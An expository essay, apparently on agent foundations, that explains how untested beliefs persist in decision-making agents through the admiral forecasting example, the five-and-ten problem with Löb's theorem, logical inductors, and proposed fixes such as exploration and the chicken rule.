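Suppose the enemy is weak on half of all days and strong on the rest. A weak enemy flees from 90% of attacks and a strong one from 50%. The admiral attacks only on weak days. One of his officers forecasts 0.9 every day and another forecasts 0.7.

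| | Officer who forecasts 0.9 | Officer who forecasts 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected Brier score, recorded attacks only | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Expected Brier score if the admiral attacked every day | 0.25 | 0.21 |

Lower scores are better, so the record favours the officer who forecasts 0.9, even though that forecast is far too high on the days when the admiral stays in port. More records of the same kind won't reveal this error. To detect it, the admiral would have to attack on some days chosen by lot, regardless of how strong the enemy looked, or simulate attacks on days when the enemy looks strong.

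### Five dollars or ten

If the admiral ever attacked on a strong day, his officers would learn something. But an agent may be certain that it will never take some action, and its beliefs about that action can then go uncorrected because they keep the agent from trying it.

If A is an action and B is its result, the probability of B given A is the probability of both divided by the probability of A. If the agent gives A a probability of 0, this is 0/0, which is undefined, so the laws of probability allow the agent to expect anything from A. If it expects something terrible, it has a good reason not to do A, and its certainty that it won't do A then turns out to be correct.

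The *five-and-ten problem* shows how this could happen to an agent that reasons only by proof. A five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill lie on a table, and the agent can take one. It is a computer program that knows its own code. It looks for proofs of how much money it gets if it takes each bill, and takes the one with the higher proven amount. Let S be this pair of statements:

- If the agent takes the five, it gets $5.
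- If the agent takes the ten, it gets $0.

The agent can talk itself into taking the five as follows:

1. Suppose the agent finds a proof of S. It compares $5 with $0 and takes the five.
2. It then gets $5, so the statement about the five is true.
3. It doesn't take the ten. In ordinary logic, "if p then q" is false only when p is true and q is false, so the statement about the ten is true as well.
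4. So if the agent proves S, S is true. Since the agent knows its own code, it can prove this too.
5. *Löb's theorem*, a result in mathematical logic, states that if a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S.
6. The agent therefore proves S and takes the five.

The agent has made no logical error. It gets the $5 it expected, and nothing it later observes will contradict S. A tester who checked S by ordinary logic would also have to mark both statements true.

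Some readers doubt that an agent of this kind would go wrong. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* points out that a proof may exist without the agent's search finding it. Step 1 is about a proof that the agent finds, while Löb's theorem guarantees only that a proof exists. The agent can also easily prove that taking the ten brings $10, and if it finds that proof first, it will take the ten. An agent built to look only for S avoids this problem, but it is a strange agent because it can never take the ten. Still, Vladimir Slepnev has constructed an example in which an agent with a sound proof system chooses the worse action for this kind of reason.

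The problem also arises for agents that use probabilities instead of proofs. *Logical inductors* are idealised reasoners whose probabilities come from a market in which simple programs bet against each other. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes how one of these programs could keep betting that an action will turn out badly. As long as the agent avoids the action, the program loses no money and can make the same bet in the next round.

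### Ways to correct the untested belief

An agent can test such beliefs by *exploring*, which means taking each available action at random with a small probability. It then has some data on the ten-dollar bill, and the pessimistic program loses its bets. Exploring can be slow and dangerous. An admiral who explored on one day in a hundred would need about 10,000 days to collect 100 attacks, and he would lose some ships. Random actions may also have different results from deliberate ones. If the enemy's spies read his plans, only an attack decided by a dice roll that morning would surprise them, so his data would make planned attacks look better than they are.

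The corresponding repair for agents that use proofs is the *chicken rule*, which makes the agent immediately take any action it proves it won't take. Suppose an agent with this rule could prove S. It can also prove that the ten is worth $10. Taking the ten can't bring both $0 and $10, so the agent could prove that it won't take the ten. The rule would then make it take the ten, and it would have proved something false. This can't happen if the proof system is sound, so the agent can't prove S. The repair depends on the proof system being sound and on the agent checking for such proofs before it does anything else.

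*5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* suggests that the agent should reason about altered copies of itself. One copy is identical to the agent except that it takes the five without further thought when it reaches this decision. Another takes the ten. The agent works out which copy would do best and does the same. Because one copy takes the ten, the statement that this copy gets $0 is false, so the circular reasoning never starts.

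This works well for the two bills, but it changes only the agent's decision. Suppose a rival had read the agent's program the day before and placed $20 under whichever bill it expected the agent to leave. The rival's guess would stay the same even though the altered copies would act differently. Researchers disagree about whether an agent should treat such a guess as fixed when it considers acting differently.

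A comment on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* attributes the whole problem to using the logical "if" in place of the counterfactual "if". This does seem to be the source of the error. "If the agent takes the ten, it gets $0" is true in the logical sense just because the agent doesn't take the ten, while "If it took the ten, it would get $0" is false because the bill is worth $10. But this diagnosis doesn't give the agent a way to calculate the counterfactual "if" when its own program fixes what it will do.

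A tester outside the agent has an easier job, because the tester can ask the agent what it expects to get from taking the ten, override its choice in a copy of the game, and count the money.
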